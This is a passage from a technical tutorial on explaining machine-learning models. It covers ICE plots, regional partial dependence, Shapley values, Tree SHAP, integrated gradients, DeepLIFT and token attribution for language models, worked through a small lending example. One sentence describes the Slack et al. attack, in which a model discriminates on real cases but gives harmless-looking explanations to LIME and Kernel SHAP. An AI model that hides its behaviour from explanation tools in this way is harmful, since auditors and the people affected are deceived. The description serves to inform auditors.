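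Apley discusses a version of this model in which both features follow a bell curve around zero and are correlated. The partial dependence curve for each feature is flat, while the ALE curve is a parabola. He sees a case for the parabola but doubts whether either curve means much by itself when the interaction is so strong. He recommends looking at a plot of both features together.

### One line for each case

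Interactions can make partial dependence misleading even when features are uncorrelated. In the lending example, the partial dependence plot for a missed payment rises by 30, although the effect is 10 for some applicants and 50 for the others.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. It draws one line per case, showing how that case's prediction changes as the chosen feature varies. Partial dependence is the average of these lines, so an ICE plot requires no additional predictions.

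If the feature has no interactions in the model, the ICE lines are parallel. It can be hard to see whether lines are parallel when they start at very different heights, so a centred ICE plot shifts them all to meet at one point, usually at the feature's lowest value. In the lending example, both centred lines start at 0, and one ends at 10 and the other at 50. A derivative ICE plot shows the slopes of the lines instead, which helps to show where in the feature's range the interaction occurs.

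Goldstein and colleagues applied this to a clinical trial with 156 depressed patients who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. They trained a model to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The partial dependence plot for the treatment was flat, as if the choice of treatment made no difference. The centred ICE lines, however, showed predicted scores ranging from about 3 points lower to about 3 points higher on paroxetine than on cognitive therapy, which is enough to matter clinically. When they coloured the lines by marital status, they found that the model generally predicted better outcomes with cognitive therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried patients.

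A flexible model can pick up such patterns from noise, so they also devised a visual test. They generated 19 artificial data sets in which the treatment had no interactions, trained the same kind of model on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 plots from these models. If the treatment had no interactions in the real data either, a viewer would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The plot from the trial was easy to spot. A similar test for the acidity of white wine gave much weaker evidence of an interaction.

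ICE plots become cluttered in large data sets. *VINE* (2019) notes that the lines cover one another and may hide interesting ones. The plots also don't show which feature makes the lines differ, and colouring the lines by a feature helps only if the analyst guesses the right one.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots don't prevent extrapolation either, because each line covers values that the case could never have. But they can make it visible. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each line at the case's real value. In the wine data, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines first fell and then rose with increasing pH, but there were no dots on the rising part, so the rise was probably a trend that the model had carried over from stronger wines.

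Hooker and Mentch similarly draw each line solid only where the data support it. They warn against averaging just the solid parts, which would credit x1 with changes that are due to x2. This happens in Model A, where the solid part of each line shrinks to a single point and the average of these points is x², the conditional average again.

### Splitting the data until the lines agree

Regional methods look for the responsible feature automatically. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) introduced REPID, which works like a decision tree but groups ICE lines instead of outcomes. It centres the lines and tries every way of dividing the cases in two by the value of one other feature. For each division, it adds up the squared distances between the lines and the average line of their group. It keeps the division with the smallest total and repeats the procedure within each group until a further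 split would bring too little improvement. Each final group gets its own partial dependence plot.

In the lending example, splitting the applicants once, by whether they have a second loan, is enough to make the centred lines identical within each group. The two regional plots rise by 10 and 50, and each is accurate for every applicant in its group.

In a slightly harder simulation, the slope of the outcome with respect to x2 was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on the features x1 and x3. The average slope was 4, which was not the slope in any of the four groups. REPID was applied to a random forest trained on 500 cases. It first split on x3, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement between the lines. Splitting on x1 removed another 14%, leaving 2.5%.

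In a model of survival on the Titanic, the overall plot showed that predicted survival fell with age until about 20 and then levelled off. The regional plots, split mainly on sex, passenger class and fare, show that the fall was steep for men in the middle and lower classes. Women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the better classes had high predicted survival at any age. These splits removed 64% of the disagreement, so the regional curves still hide a good deal of variation.

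REPID handles one feature at a time and usually finds different regions for each, which is awkward when several features matter. It also relies on ICE lines, which extrapolate. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which looks for one set of regions that suits several features and can use ALE or SHAP scores in place of partial dependence.

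The choice between partial dependence and ALE matters when features are strongly correlated. In one simulation, the effect of x1 changed sign with x3, so x3 was the correct feature to split on. With a neural network and a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x3, GADGET made the correct first split in 70% of 30 runs when it used partial dependence, and in all 30 when it used ALE. With correlations of 0.7 or less, both versions made the correct split in every run. When the model was a sum of smooth curves that already contained the correct interaction, partial dependence failed in only one run at a correlation of 0.9. This fits Hooker and Mentch's diagnosis that partial dependence misleads only when features are correlated and the model is flexible.

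ALE tends to produce too many regions. In a simulation with independent features and five correct regions, partial dependence produced a median of five regions for both boosted trees and a random forest, while ALE produced a median of seven for boosted trees and nine for the random forest. With more regions, there are more plots to read, and each is based on fewer cases.

### Searching for informative plots

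A model with 50 features and 1,000 cases has 50,000 ICE lines, too many to inspect by hand. Inouye and colleagues select lines automatically by scoring how strongly each one departs from what the analyst expects. For example, if a loan score should only rise with income, their method finds the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls for each line and measures the gap between the two. Other scores compare the line with a straight one or with the output of another model.

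The method can also change several features at once. In a loan example, varying the loan amount and the applicant's age together revealed a direction in which the model's score went up and down. Plots that vary one feature at a time can fail to show such behaviour.

The search is useful for finding faults in a model before anybody relies on it. But it is designed to select extreme cases, so its plots give little information about how the model treats a typical applicant.

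### Checking a published plot

Readers of a published partial dependence plot usually can't rerun the model, but a few checks don't require it:

- **Individual lines.** If the plot shows neither ICE lines nor their spread, a flat curve may mean that the feature has no effect or that opposite effects cancel. Palar and colleagues call such misleadingly flat curves a serious hazard in safety-critical work.
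- **Correlations and type of model.** A strong correlation matters little for a linear regression and a great deal for a random forest or a neural network. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider correlation the norm in large observational data sets, so a report that doesn't mention it has probably not ruled it out.
- **An ALE curve for comparison.** If the features are independent, ALE and partial dependence have the same shape apart from estimation error. A clear difference therefore points to correlated features, but it doesn't prove that the model extrapolates badly. The two curves differ for x1·x2 even though that formula is the whole model.
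- **The ends of the curve.** Dots or tick marks should show where the data lie. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) takes a cautious approach and summarises each ALE curve by its change between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the feature, which leaves out the sparse ends.
- **The remaining disagreement.** A regional plot should come with the number of cases in each region and the share of the disagreement that the splits removed. At 97.5%, a regional curve describes nearly everyone in its group, while at 64% it is still a rough average.

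## Computing scores that add up to one prediction

A curve describes many cases at once, even when it covers only one region of the data, but an applicant who scored 70 is more likely to ask how the model reached that score. Additive scores explain a single prediction by dividing the gap between it and a reference value among the model's inputs. In case A, the gap is 45 points. The scores must add up to the gap, a requirement called efficiency, completeness, local accuracy or summation-to-delta, depending on the method.

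### The Shapley value

Of the many splits with the right total, the Shapley value picks one by a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. For a model, the features take the place of the people, and a value function v(S) takes the place of the proceeds. It gives the model's prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, the score of feature i is

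φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the number of ways to put n things in order. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i becomes known after the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The sum is therefore an average over all orders.

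The formula leaves the value function open. According to Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, most recent papers and software use the marginal average, although the original SHAP paper used the conditional one. With the marginal average,

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the definition of partial dependence, evaluated at the case's own values. Liu and colleagues define SHAP this way. The earlier partial dependence calculations therefore already contain everything needed to score the applicant with a missed payment and a second loan. The value function is 25 when nothing is known, 40 when only the missed payment is known, 45 when only the second loan is known, and 70 when both are.

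| Order of revealing | Change from the missed payment | Change from the second loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 40 − 25 = 15 | 70 − 40 = 30 | 45 |
| Second loan first | 70 − 45 = 25 | 45 − 25 = 20 | 45 |
| Average (the score) | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Each feature has a larger effect when it comes second, because the model adds extra points for having both. Liu and colleagues write a feature's score as its own effect, plus half of each two-feature interaction that includes it, a third of each three-feature interaction that includes it, and so on. Here the missed payment gets 15 + 10/2 = 20 and the second loan gets 20 + 10/2 = 25.

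If a feature has no interactions, its score is just the height of its partial dependence curve at the case's value, minus the mean prediction. In a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee note, this equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. With interactions, two cases can have the same feature value and different scores, as happens with all four kinds of applicant in case A:

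| Applicant (x1, x2) | Prediction | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −10 | −15 | −25 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | −25 | −15 |
| (0, 1) | 20 | −20 | 15 | −5 |
| (1, 1) | 70 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

A missed payment gets a score of 10 for an applicant without a second loan and 20 for an applicant with one. The absence of a missed payment also gets a score, which is −20 for the applicant with only a second loan, because that applicant avoids the extra points for having both.

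A score of 20 doesn't show how much of it comes from an interaction. Liu and colleagues prefer to report the separate effects of 15 and 20 and the interaction of 10 individually. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, proposed a compromise called SHAP interaction values, which form a table with a row and a column for each feature. For the applicant with both features, the diagonal contains 15 and 20, and each of the other two cells contains 5, half of the interaction. Each row sums to that feature's ordinary score.

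### Four conditions that single out the rule

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions for every value function. Whitehouse and colleagues state them for players in a game, and they carry over to models as follows:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the prediction minus the value when nothing is known.
- Symmetry: if two features would change the value by the same amount whatever else is known, they get the same score.
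- Null player, also called dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets a score of 0. With marginal averages, this covers any feature that the model ignores.
- Linearity, of which additivity is a part: if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The scores for a random forest are therefore the averages of the scores for its trees.

The lending example shows why no other split meets all four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* outlines the general proof, which breaks the value function into simple pieces. In case A, the pieces are a constant 25, another 15 once x1 is known, another 20 once x2 is known, and another 10 once both are known. In the piece worth 15, x2 is a null player, so by efficiency x1 gets all of it. Likewise, x2 gets all of the piece worth 20. The two features play identical roles in the piece worth 10, so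 symmetry and efficiency give each of them 5. Linearity then requires adding up these shares, which gives x1 a score of 20 and x2 a score of 25. Any value function, for any number of features, can be broken into pieces like these.

The equal split of the 10 points is perhaps the most debatable step. Neither feature produces those points alone, so there is no obvious reason to favour either, but this is an argument about fairness, not a fact about the model. The proof also takes the value function as given, so two analysts who accept all four conditions can still get different scores if they disagree about what the model predicts when a feature is unknown.

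Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from different conditions, the most important of which is consistency. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, regardless of which other features are known, the feature's score must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee show that Saabas, a quick method for trees, violates this condition. Saabas follows a case down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature on which the tree has just split.

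Saabas scores depend on the order in which a tree splits on features, as two small models of disease risk show. In model A, the risk is 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everybody else. Model B adds 10 points to that risk for any patient with a cough, so coughing matters more. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and the patient being scored has both symptoms. If the tree for model A splits on fever first, the average prediction goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so Saabas gives fever 20 and cough 40. If the tree for model B splits on cough first, the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and the score for cough drops to 25. The Shapley values are 30 for each symptom in model A, and 30 for fever and 35 for cough in model B.

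Lundberg, Erion and Lee also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This supports the Shapley value when two features play identical roles, but it doesn't show what people would prefer when the roles differ.

### Enumerating, sampling and using the structure of trees

Calculating the scores exactly requires evaluating the value function for every set of features, and d features have 2^d sets. Two features need four values, as above, but twenty need 1,048,576. If each value is an average over 100 rows of data, scoring one case with twenty features takes about 105 million model calls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit at roughly 20 features.

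Sampling avoids most of this work. The analyst draws a random order of the features, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the value changes at each step. Averaging each feature's changes over many orders gives an estimate of its score. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) applies this method to climate models, where a single value may require a full simulation. One order of d features needs d + 1 values, which the analyst can store and reuse because different orders often pass through the same set of features. The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of its recorded changes divided by the square root of the number of orders. The number of orders needed to keep all the errors small grows only with the logarithm of d.

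In the lending example, the change from the missed payment is 15 or 25 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 5. With 100 random orders, the estimate of its score, 20, would typically be off by about 0.5. The changes within each order sum to 45, so the estimated scores also sum to 45, even after a single order. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the analyst has sampled enough orders. Kernel SHAP, another method that works for any model, estimates the scores by regression.

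Exact scores for models with many features are generally feasible only if the model has a structure that an algorithm can exploit, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes. Decision trees have such a structure. By linearity, an algorithm can score each leaf of a tree separately and add up the results. Suppose the lending model is a tree with four leaves. For the applicant with both features in case A, each leaf contributes the following amounts to the value function and to the scores:

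| Leaf | Nothing known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (x1 = 1, x2 = 0) | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| 20 (x1 = 0, x2 = 1) | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 (x1 = 1, x2 = 1) | 17.5 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| Sum | 25 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 20 | 25 |

The leaf with value 0 contributes nothing to the scores. In a larger model, any feature that the path to a leaf doesn't test is a null player for that leaf, so only the features on the path can get a nonzero score from it, however many features the model has.

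Tree SHAP, the algorithm by Lundberg, Erion and Lee, tracks what share of all sets of features would reach each node as it moves down the tree, without listing the sets even for a single path. It tracks each set size separately because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on size. For T trees with L leaves each, depth D and M features, this reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D². A model of 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

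This version of Tree SHAP, called path-dependent, computes its averages from the number of training rows that went down each branch. Friedman's fast method for partial dependence uses the same shortcut, and Liu and colleagues prove that the scores are inconsistent in the same way. The differences can be large enough to reverse the ranking of the features. In case B, a tree that splits on x1 first gives the applicant with both features a score of 26 for the missed payment and 13 for the second loan, while a tree that splits on x2 first gives 9.5 and 29.5. Both pairs sum to the correct total of 39.

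The alternative is to average over an explicit background data set. This removes the dependence on the tree's layout but used to be slow, and Liu and colleagues report that a common implementation used at most 100 background rows. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduced WOODELF, which computes these scores in linear time and is the forerunner of WOODELF++.

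The path-dependent version is nevertheless still the most widely used for trees, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), which presents a faster way to compute it. The method replaces random orders with random arrival times between 0 and 1. At time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p. In case A, the missed payment adds 15 if the second loan is still unknown and 25 if it is known, so at time p it adds 15 + 10p on average. Averaging this over all values of p gives 20, the Shapley value. For trees, the expression is always a polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight fixed points gives the Shapley value as accurately as the usual number format allows. On 12 benchmark models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor. The developers of XGBoost have merged it into their library in place of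 the older routine. The method changes only the speed, so the scores still depend on how the tree is arranged.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks have no leaves to add up, so methods for explaining them can use gradients instead. A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. Software can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass through the network.

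The gradient at the case itself is unreliable for computing scores that add up to the prediction. In the lending formula, the gradients at (1, 1) are 10 + 40 = 50 for x1 and 20 + 40 = 60 for x2. Multiplying them by the feature values gives scores that sum to 110, although the prediction is only 70. Gradients also commonly give scores that are too low. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though it accounts for the entire output.

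Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1.

The reference in this example is (0, 0), the applicant with neither feature, and we treat the lending formula as if its inputs could take any value between 0 and 1. Along the line, x1 and x2 both equal α. The gradient for x1 is 10 + 40α, which averages 30, and the gradient for x2 is 20 + 40α, which averages 40. These averages are the scores, and they sum to 70, the difference between the prediction being explained and the prediction at the reference. They aren't comparable with the earlier scores of 20 and 25, because those sum to the 45-point difference between the prediction and the population average.

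The scores always sum to the difference between the two predictions, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Over a very short step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's step. Adding up these changes gives the whole change in output, and integrated gradients keeps a separate total for each feature. A computer has to use a finite number of steps, typically between 20 and 300. If an analyst takes ten steps in the lending example and uses the gradient at the end of each, the scores are 32 and 42, which sum to 74. With 100 steps, the sum is 70.4. The analyst can therefore detect some of the error by checking the total, which isn't possible with sampled orders.

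The Shapley values with the same single reference are also 30 and 40. Revealing features one at a time moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the edges of a square. Changing x1 first gives scores of 10 and 60 for x1 and x2, and changing x2 first gives 50 and 20. The Shapley value averages the scores from the two orders, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. The results agree for this formula but not in general. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x1, x2), with a reference of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the diagonal line from the reference to the case. The Shapley value assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

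Integrated gradients takes much less computation than averaging over random orders when the input is large. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one random order takes about 10,000 model calls. But integrated gradients needs a model with useful gradients. It fails on a decision tree, whose output changes only in jumps at the splits, because the gradients are 0 almost everywhere. It may also evaluate a model at inputs that make no sense, such as half a missed payment.

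Sundararajan and colleagues supported their choice with conditions similar to Shapley's. One, implementation invariance, requires that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the claims that only integrated gradients meets these conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument by adding or changing conditions. Economists had already used the same formula, called the Aumann–Shapley rule, to divide the cost of a project according to each participant's demand.

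### Passing scores backward through a network

Other methods divide the output layer by layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), passes the network's output score backward. In the basic rule, each unit distributes its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed. The shares in every layer sum to the prediction score, a principle that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls layer-wise conservation. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), instead divides the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a reference input. It runs the network on both inputs and gives each unit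 a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It then chains the multipliers backward, much as ordinary training chains gradients.

For yes/no inputs, the lending model is equivalent to a small network, 10·x1 + 20·x2 + 40·h, where h equals x1 + x2 − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input to h rises by 2, from −1 to 1, and its output rises by 1, so the multiplier is ½. In one backward pass, DeepLIFT therefore gives x1 a score of 10 + 40·½ = 30 and x2 a score of 20 + 40·½ = 40, the same scores as integrated gradients. The methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues show that both propagation methods can violate implementation invariance, because chained multipliers, unlike chained gradients, depend on how the network divides the calculation into steps. Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's simple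 multiplier rule gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to one input, so they added a version that treats positive and negative contributions separately to bring the scores closer to Shapley values.

### Scores for generated text

A lender's model returns one number, but a language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability for every possible next token. To compute additive scores for its prompt, an analyst must first decide what total to divide. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, use the log-probability of a chosen span of the response, such as the final answer or the whole text:

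F = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y before t),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over the positions in the span. They keep the response fixed and compute F twice, once with the original prompt and once with the prompt tokens under study replaced by the marker that normally ends a text. The total to divide is the difference, ΔF. The logarithms are natural, so a difference of 2.3 means that the original tokens make the span about ten times as probable.

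Each prompt token gets a positive score if it supports the response and a negative score if it opposes it. In one example, the prompt contains a question about the author of a play and a passage that mentions both William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. Adding up the scores of the tokens in a name, a sentence or a passage gives its total score.

DeltaTrace computes the scores in a similar way to DeepLIFT, with two runs of the model and one backward pass. For an operation with a single input, it uses the change in output divided by the change in input between the runs. Language models also contain many products in which both factors change. An attention layer, for example, multiplies the information at each earlier position by a weight that determines how much of it to use, and masking the prompt alters both. For a product of a and b, DeltaTrace uses

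Δ(ab) = (average b)·Δa + (average a)·Δb,

where the averages are over the two runs. This splits the joint effect equally. Applied to 40·x1·x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the rule gives each feature 20, so the lending scores are again 30 and 40. Liang and colleagues derive similar rules for other operations, including the step that makes attention weights sum to 1 and the recurrent memory that some newer models use alongside attention. Every rule reproduces its operation's change exactly, so nothing gets lost on the way back and the token scores sum to ΔF.

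Other ways of splitting the products would also give the correct sum, so the sum cannot show that the scores point to the right tokens. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do on 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. In the recovery tests, they checked how much of the known evidence was among the highest-scoring parts of the prompt. In the deletion tests, they masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step and measured how quickly the response became less probable. A lower deletion score means a faster drop. The table compares DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier method from 2026, on the model Qwen3-8B.

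| Test | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, two values of one key | 77.8% | 53.5% |
| Evidence found, eight keys | 13.6% | 7.7% |
| Evidence found, tracking variables (average of four tasks) | 87.8% | 76.6% |
| Questions with all supporting facts found (HotpotQA) | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| Deletion score, mathematics problems | 0.232 | 0.349 |
| Deletion score, eight keys | 0.429 | 0.352 |

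DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for the values of several keys at once. On HotpotQA, a version of relevance propagation for attention layers found all the facts for 42 of the 48 questions, one more than DeltaTrace. Masking parts of the prompt one at a time, the most direct approach, recovered only 30% of the evidence in the variable-tracking tasks. On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

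DeltaTrace's extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 gigabytes of memory, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used up to 21.5 gigabytes.

The recovery results are probably the stronger evidence. The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses for its reference, so it measures nearly the same quantity that the method divides. The recovery tests don't have this problem, but they assume that the model relied on the passages the task designers marked as evidence.

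## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula needs a prediction for every set of known features, but a model like the lender's can't run with an input left blank. The analyst has to fill each gap with values from random applicants, values from similar applicants, a fixed reference value or some other substitute. The scores add up to the right total with any of these choices, but each choice divides that total differently among the features.

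### Two sets of scores for one applicant

In case B, most people with either a missed payment or a second loan also have the other. For the applicant with both, the model returns 70 and the mean prediction is 31, which leaves 39 points to divide.

| What is known | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 31 |
| Missed payment | 40 | 58 |
| Second loan | 45 | 60 |
| Both | 70 | 70 |
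| **Score for the missed payment** | 17 | 18.5 |
| **Score for the second loan** | 22 | 20.5 |

With conditional averages, the missed payment adds 27 points if it comes first but only 10 if it comes second, because a second loan already suggests that the applicant has missed a payment. The two sets of scores are still fairly close, and both rank the second loan first.

The gap widens if the lender's files contain a third feature, x3, an exact copy of x1 that the formula never uses. The marginal scores stay at 17 and 22, with 0 for x3. The conditional scores become 10.67 for x1, 17.67 for x2 and 10.67 for x3. Because x3 carries the same information as x1, it gets more than a quarter of the points even though the model doesn't use it. The second loan's score also drops by almost 3 points because the missed payment is recorded twice. If the analyst treats the two copies as one feature, the conditional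 scores return to 18.5 and 20.5.

This looks like a violation of the null-player condition, but that condition applies to the value function, and x3 does change the conditional average.

Marginal scores have the opposite weakness. A second model could use the same formula with x3 in place of x1. Because x1 and x3 are always equal, the two models would give every possible applicant the same prediction. Their conditional scores would also be identical, but the marginal scores would move all 17 points from x1 to x3.

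### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal average. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) writes this average as E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means setting the known features to these values, as in an experiment. Setting x3 has no effect on the output, so its score should be zero.

Aas et al. and Frye et al. developed methods for the conditional average. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing conditional scores, warns that marginal scores can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. This happens because marginal scores, like partial dependence curves, rely on the model's output for implausible combinations of values.

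Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither average is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the scores should be true to the model or true to the data. They compare the two averages on credit risk and biological discovery, and find that each works better in one of these applications.

Marginal scores suit an applicant who wants a lower risk score, because the applicant needs to know which records the formula uses, and correcting x3 would not change the result. A biologist with a model of gene activity is more likely to ask which genes carry information about a disease, and conditional scores suit that question. If two genes always rise and fall together, the model may use only one of them by an accident of training, but conditional scores give credit to both. A conditional score is the wrong evidence for an auditor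 who wants to know whether a lender's model takes sex as an input, since the score can be far from 0 just because sex is correlated with income.

Marginal scores can also mislead an auditor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that one can train a model that discriminates on real cases but still gets harmless-looking explanations. The attack works because LIME and Kernel SHAP query the model on many unrealistic inputs, and the model behaves differently on those.

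Conditional averages are also harder to compute. In case B, many applicants share each feature value, but hardly any two people have exactly the same income. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) includes a version that conditions directly on the training rows. If every value in the data occurs in only one row, knowing any single feature identifies the row. The average then equals the model's prediction for that row, and every feature gets an equal score, whatever the model does. Analysts therefore have to estimate the conditional averages. Aas and colleagues use a multivariate normal distribution or a related model called a copula, and Frye and colleagues train a generative model to fill in the missing features. Analysts then have to check this extra model as well as the one they are explaining.

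For tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using marginal scores by default and also discussing conditional scores when two columns are related by definition. It cites a theorem by Janzing and colleagues that the two kinds of score can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. A report that gives "the Shapley value" of a feature is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the average is marginal or conditional.

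### Choosing a reference for gradient methods

Integrated gradients needs no averages over applicants, but it does need a reference input. For the applicant with both features, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Reference | Prediction at the reference | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature (0, 0) | 0 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Missed payment only (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
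| Second loan only (0, 1) | 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average input (0.5, 0.5) | 25 | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Random applicants from case B, averaged | 31 | 17 | 22 | 39 |

In case B, the average input represents the average applicant poorly. The model predicts 25 for the average input, but its mean prediction across applicants is 31, because the interaction gives high scores to the many applicants who have both features.

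The last row averages the scores over references drawn at random from case B, and it matches the marginal Shapley values. Integrated gradients doesn't always match them, but marginal Shapley values are always an average of single-reference Shapley values over the background data. Choosing the background data therefore also means choosing the references. If a lender used only applicants with a second loan as the background in case B, the missed payment would get 10 points and the second loan 0.

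Changing the reference can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a model adds one point for every 1,000 of income, and an applicant earns 30,000 where the mean is 50,000. Income gets +30 against a reference of zero and −20 against the mean. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which zero and mean references gave opposite signs for most features of the same input.

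Zero is an especially poor reference for images because it usually means black. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, so a black pixel always gets a score of 0, even if the model used the object's black parts to classify it. A blurred or average image avoids this, but the scores then explain how the prediction differs from the one for that image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that different references answer different questions, so dependence on the reference isn't a fault in itself. It becomes one when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones.

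### Reporting interactions instead of halving them

The Shapley value gives each of two interacting features half of their interaction. Analysts can report the interaction separately instead, but its size depends on how they define "absent", just as the scores do.

| Meaning of "absent" | x1 by itself | x2 by itself | Interaction | Scores after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal average, case A | 15 | 20 | 10 | 20 and 25 |
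| Marginal average, case B | 9 | 14 | 16 | 17 and 22 |
| Conditional average, case B | 27 | 29 | −17 | 18.5 and 20.5 |
| Reference (0, 0) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 30 and 40 |

The model adds extra points for having both features, but the interaction computed with the conditional average is −17. Each feature contains most of the information in the other, so their separate contributions of 27 and 29 add up to 17 more than the 39 points available. Someone who saw only the −17 might wrongly conclude that the model treats the two features as substitutes, because the number doesn't show that the overlap is in the data.

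With many features, the main difficulty is the number of possible interactions. Xu and colleagues compare three explanations of one prediction, made from ten features, that demand for rental bikes would be high. In the ordinary SHAP scores, winter and humidity counted towards high demand and a medium temperature counted against it, which is hard to make sense of. NSHAP gives a separate score to each of the 1,024 sets of features. For this prediction, 751 of those scores were not zero, and temperature appeared in strong interactions, some positive and some negative.

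The iSHAP method sorts the features into groups and gives each group one score. For the bike prediction, it grouped season, humidity and temperature because the day was dry and warm for winter. It also grouped the weekday with the wind speed because it was a Saturday with little wind.

To choose the groups, iSHAP minimises

(prediction − sum of the groups' values)² + λ·(number of feature pairs that share a group),

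where it measures the prediction and the values from the mean, and λ is a penalty that keeps the groups small. In case A, keeping the two features apart leaves an error of (45 − 15 − 20)² = 100. Putting them together removes the error and adds one pair, so the method groups them if λ is below 100, and the group then gets all 45 points.

Ten features can be grouped in 115,975 ways. To reduce the search, iSHAP first runs a statistical test on every pair and only groups features connected by a chain of significant interactions. The test averages each pair's interaction over different sets of other known features, so it can miss an interaction that is positive for some sets and negative for others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may wrongly rule out some pairs.

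### When the deciding feature scores zero

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues have argued that Shapley scores can mislead even when calculated exactly. They begin with sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that contains no unnecessary features, and irrelevant otherwise.

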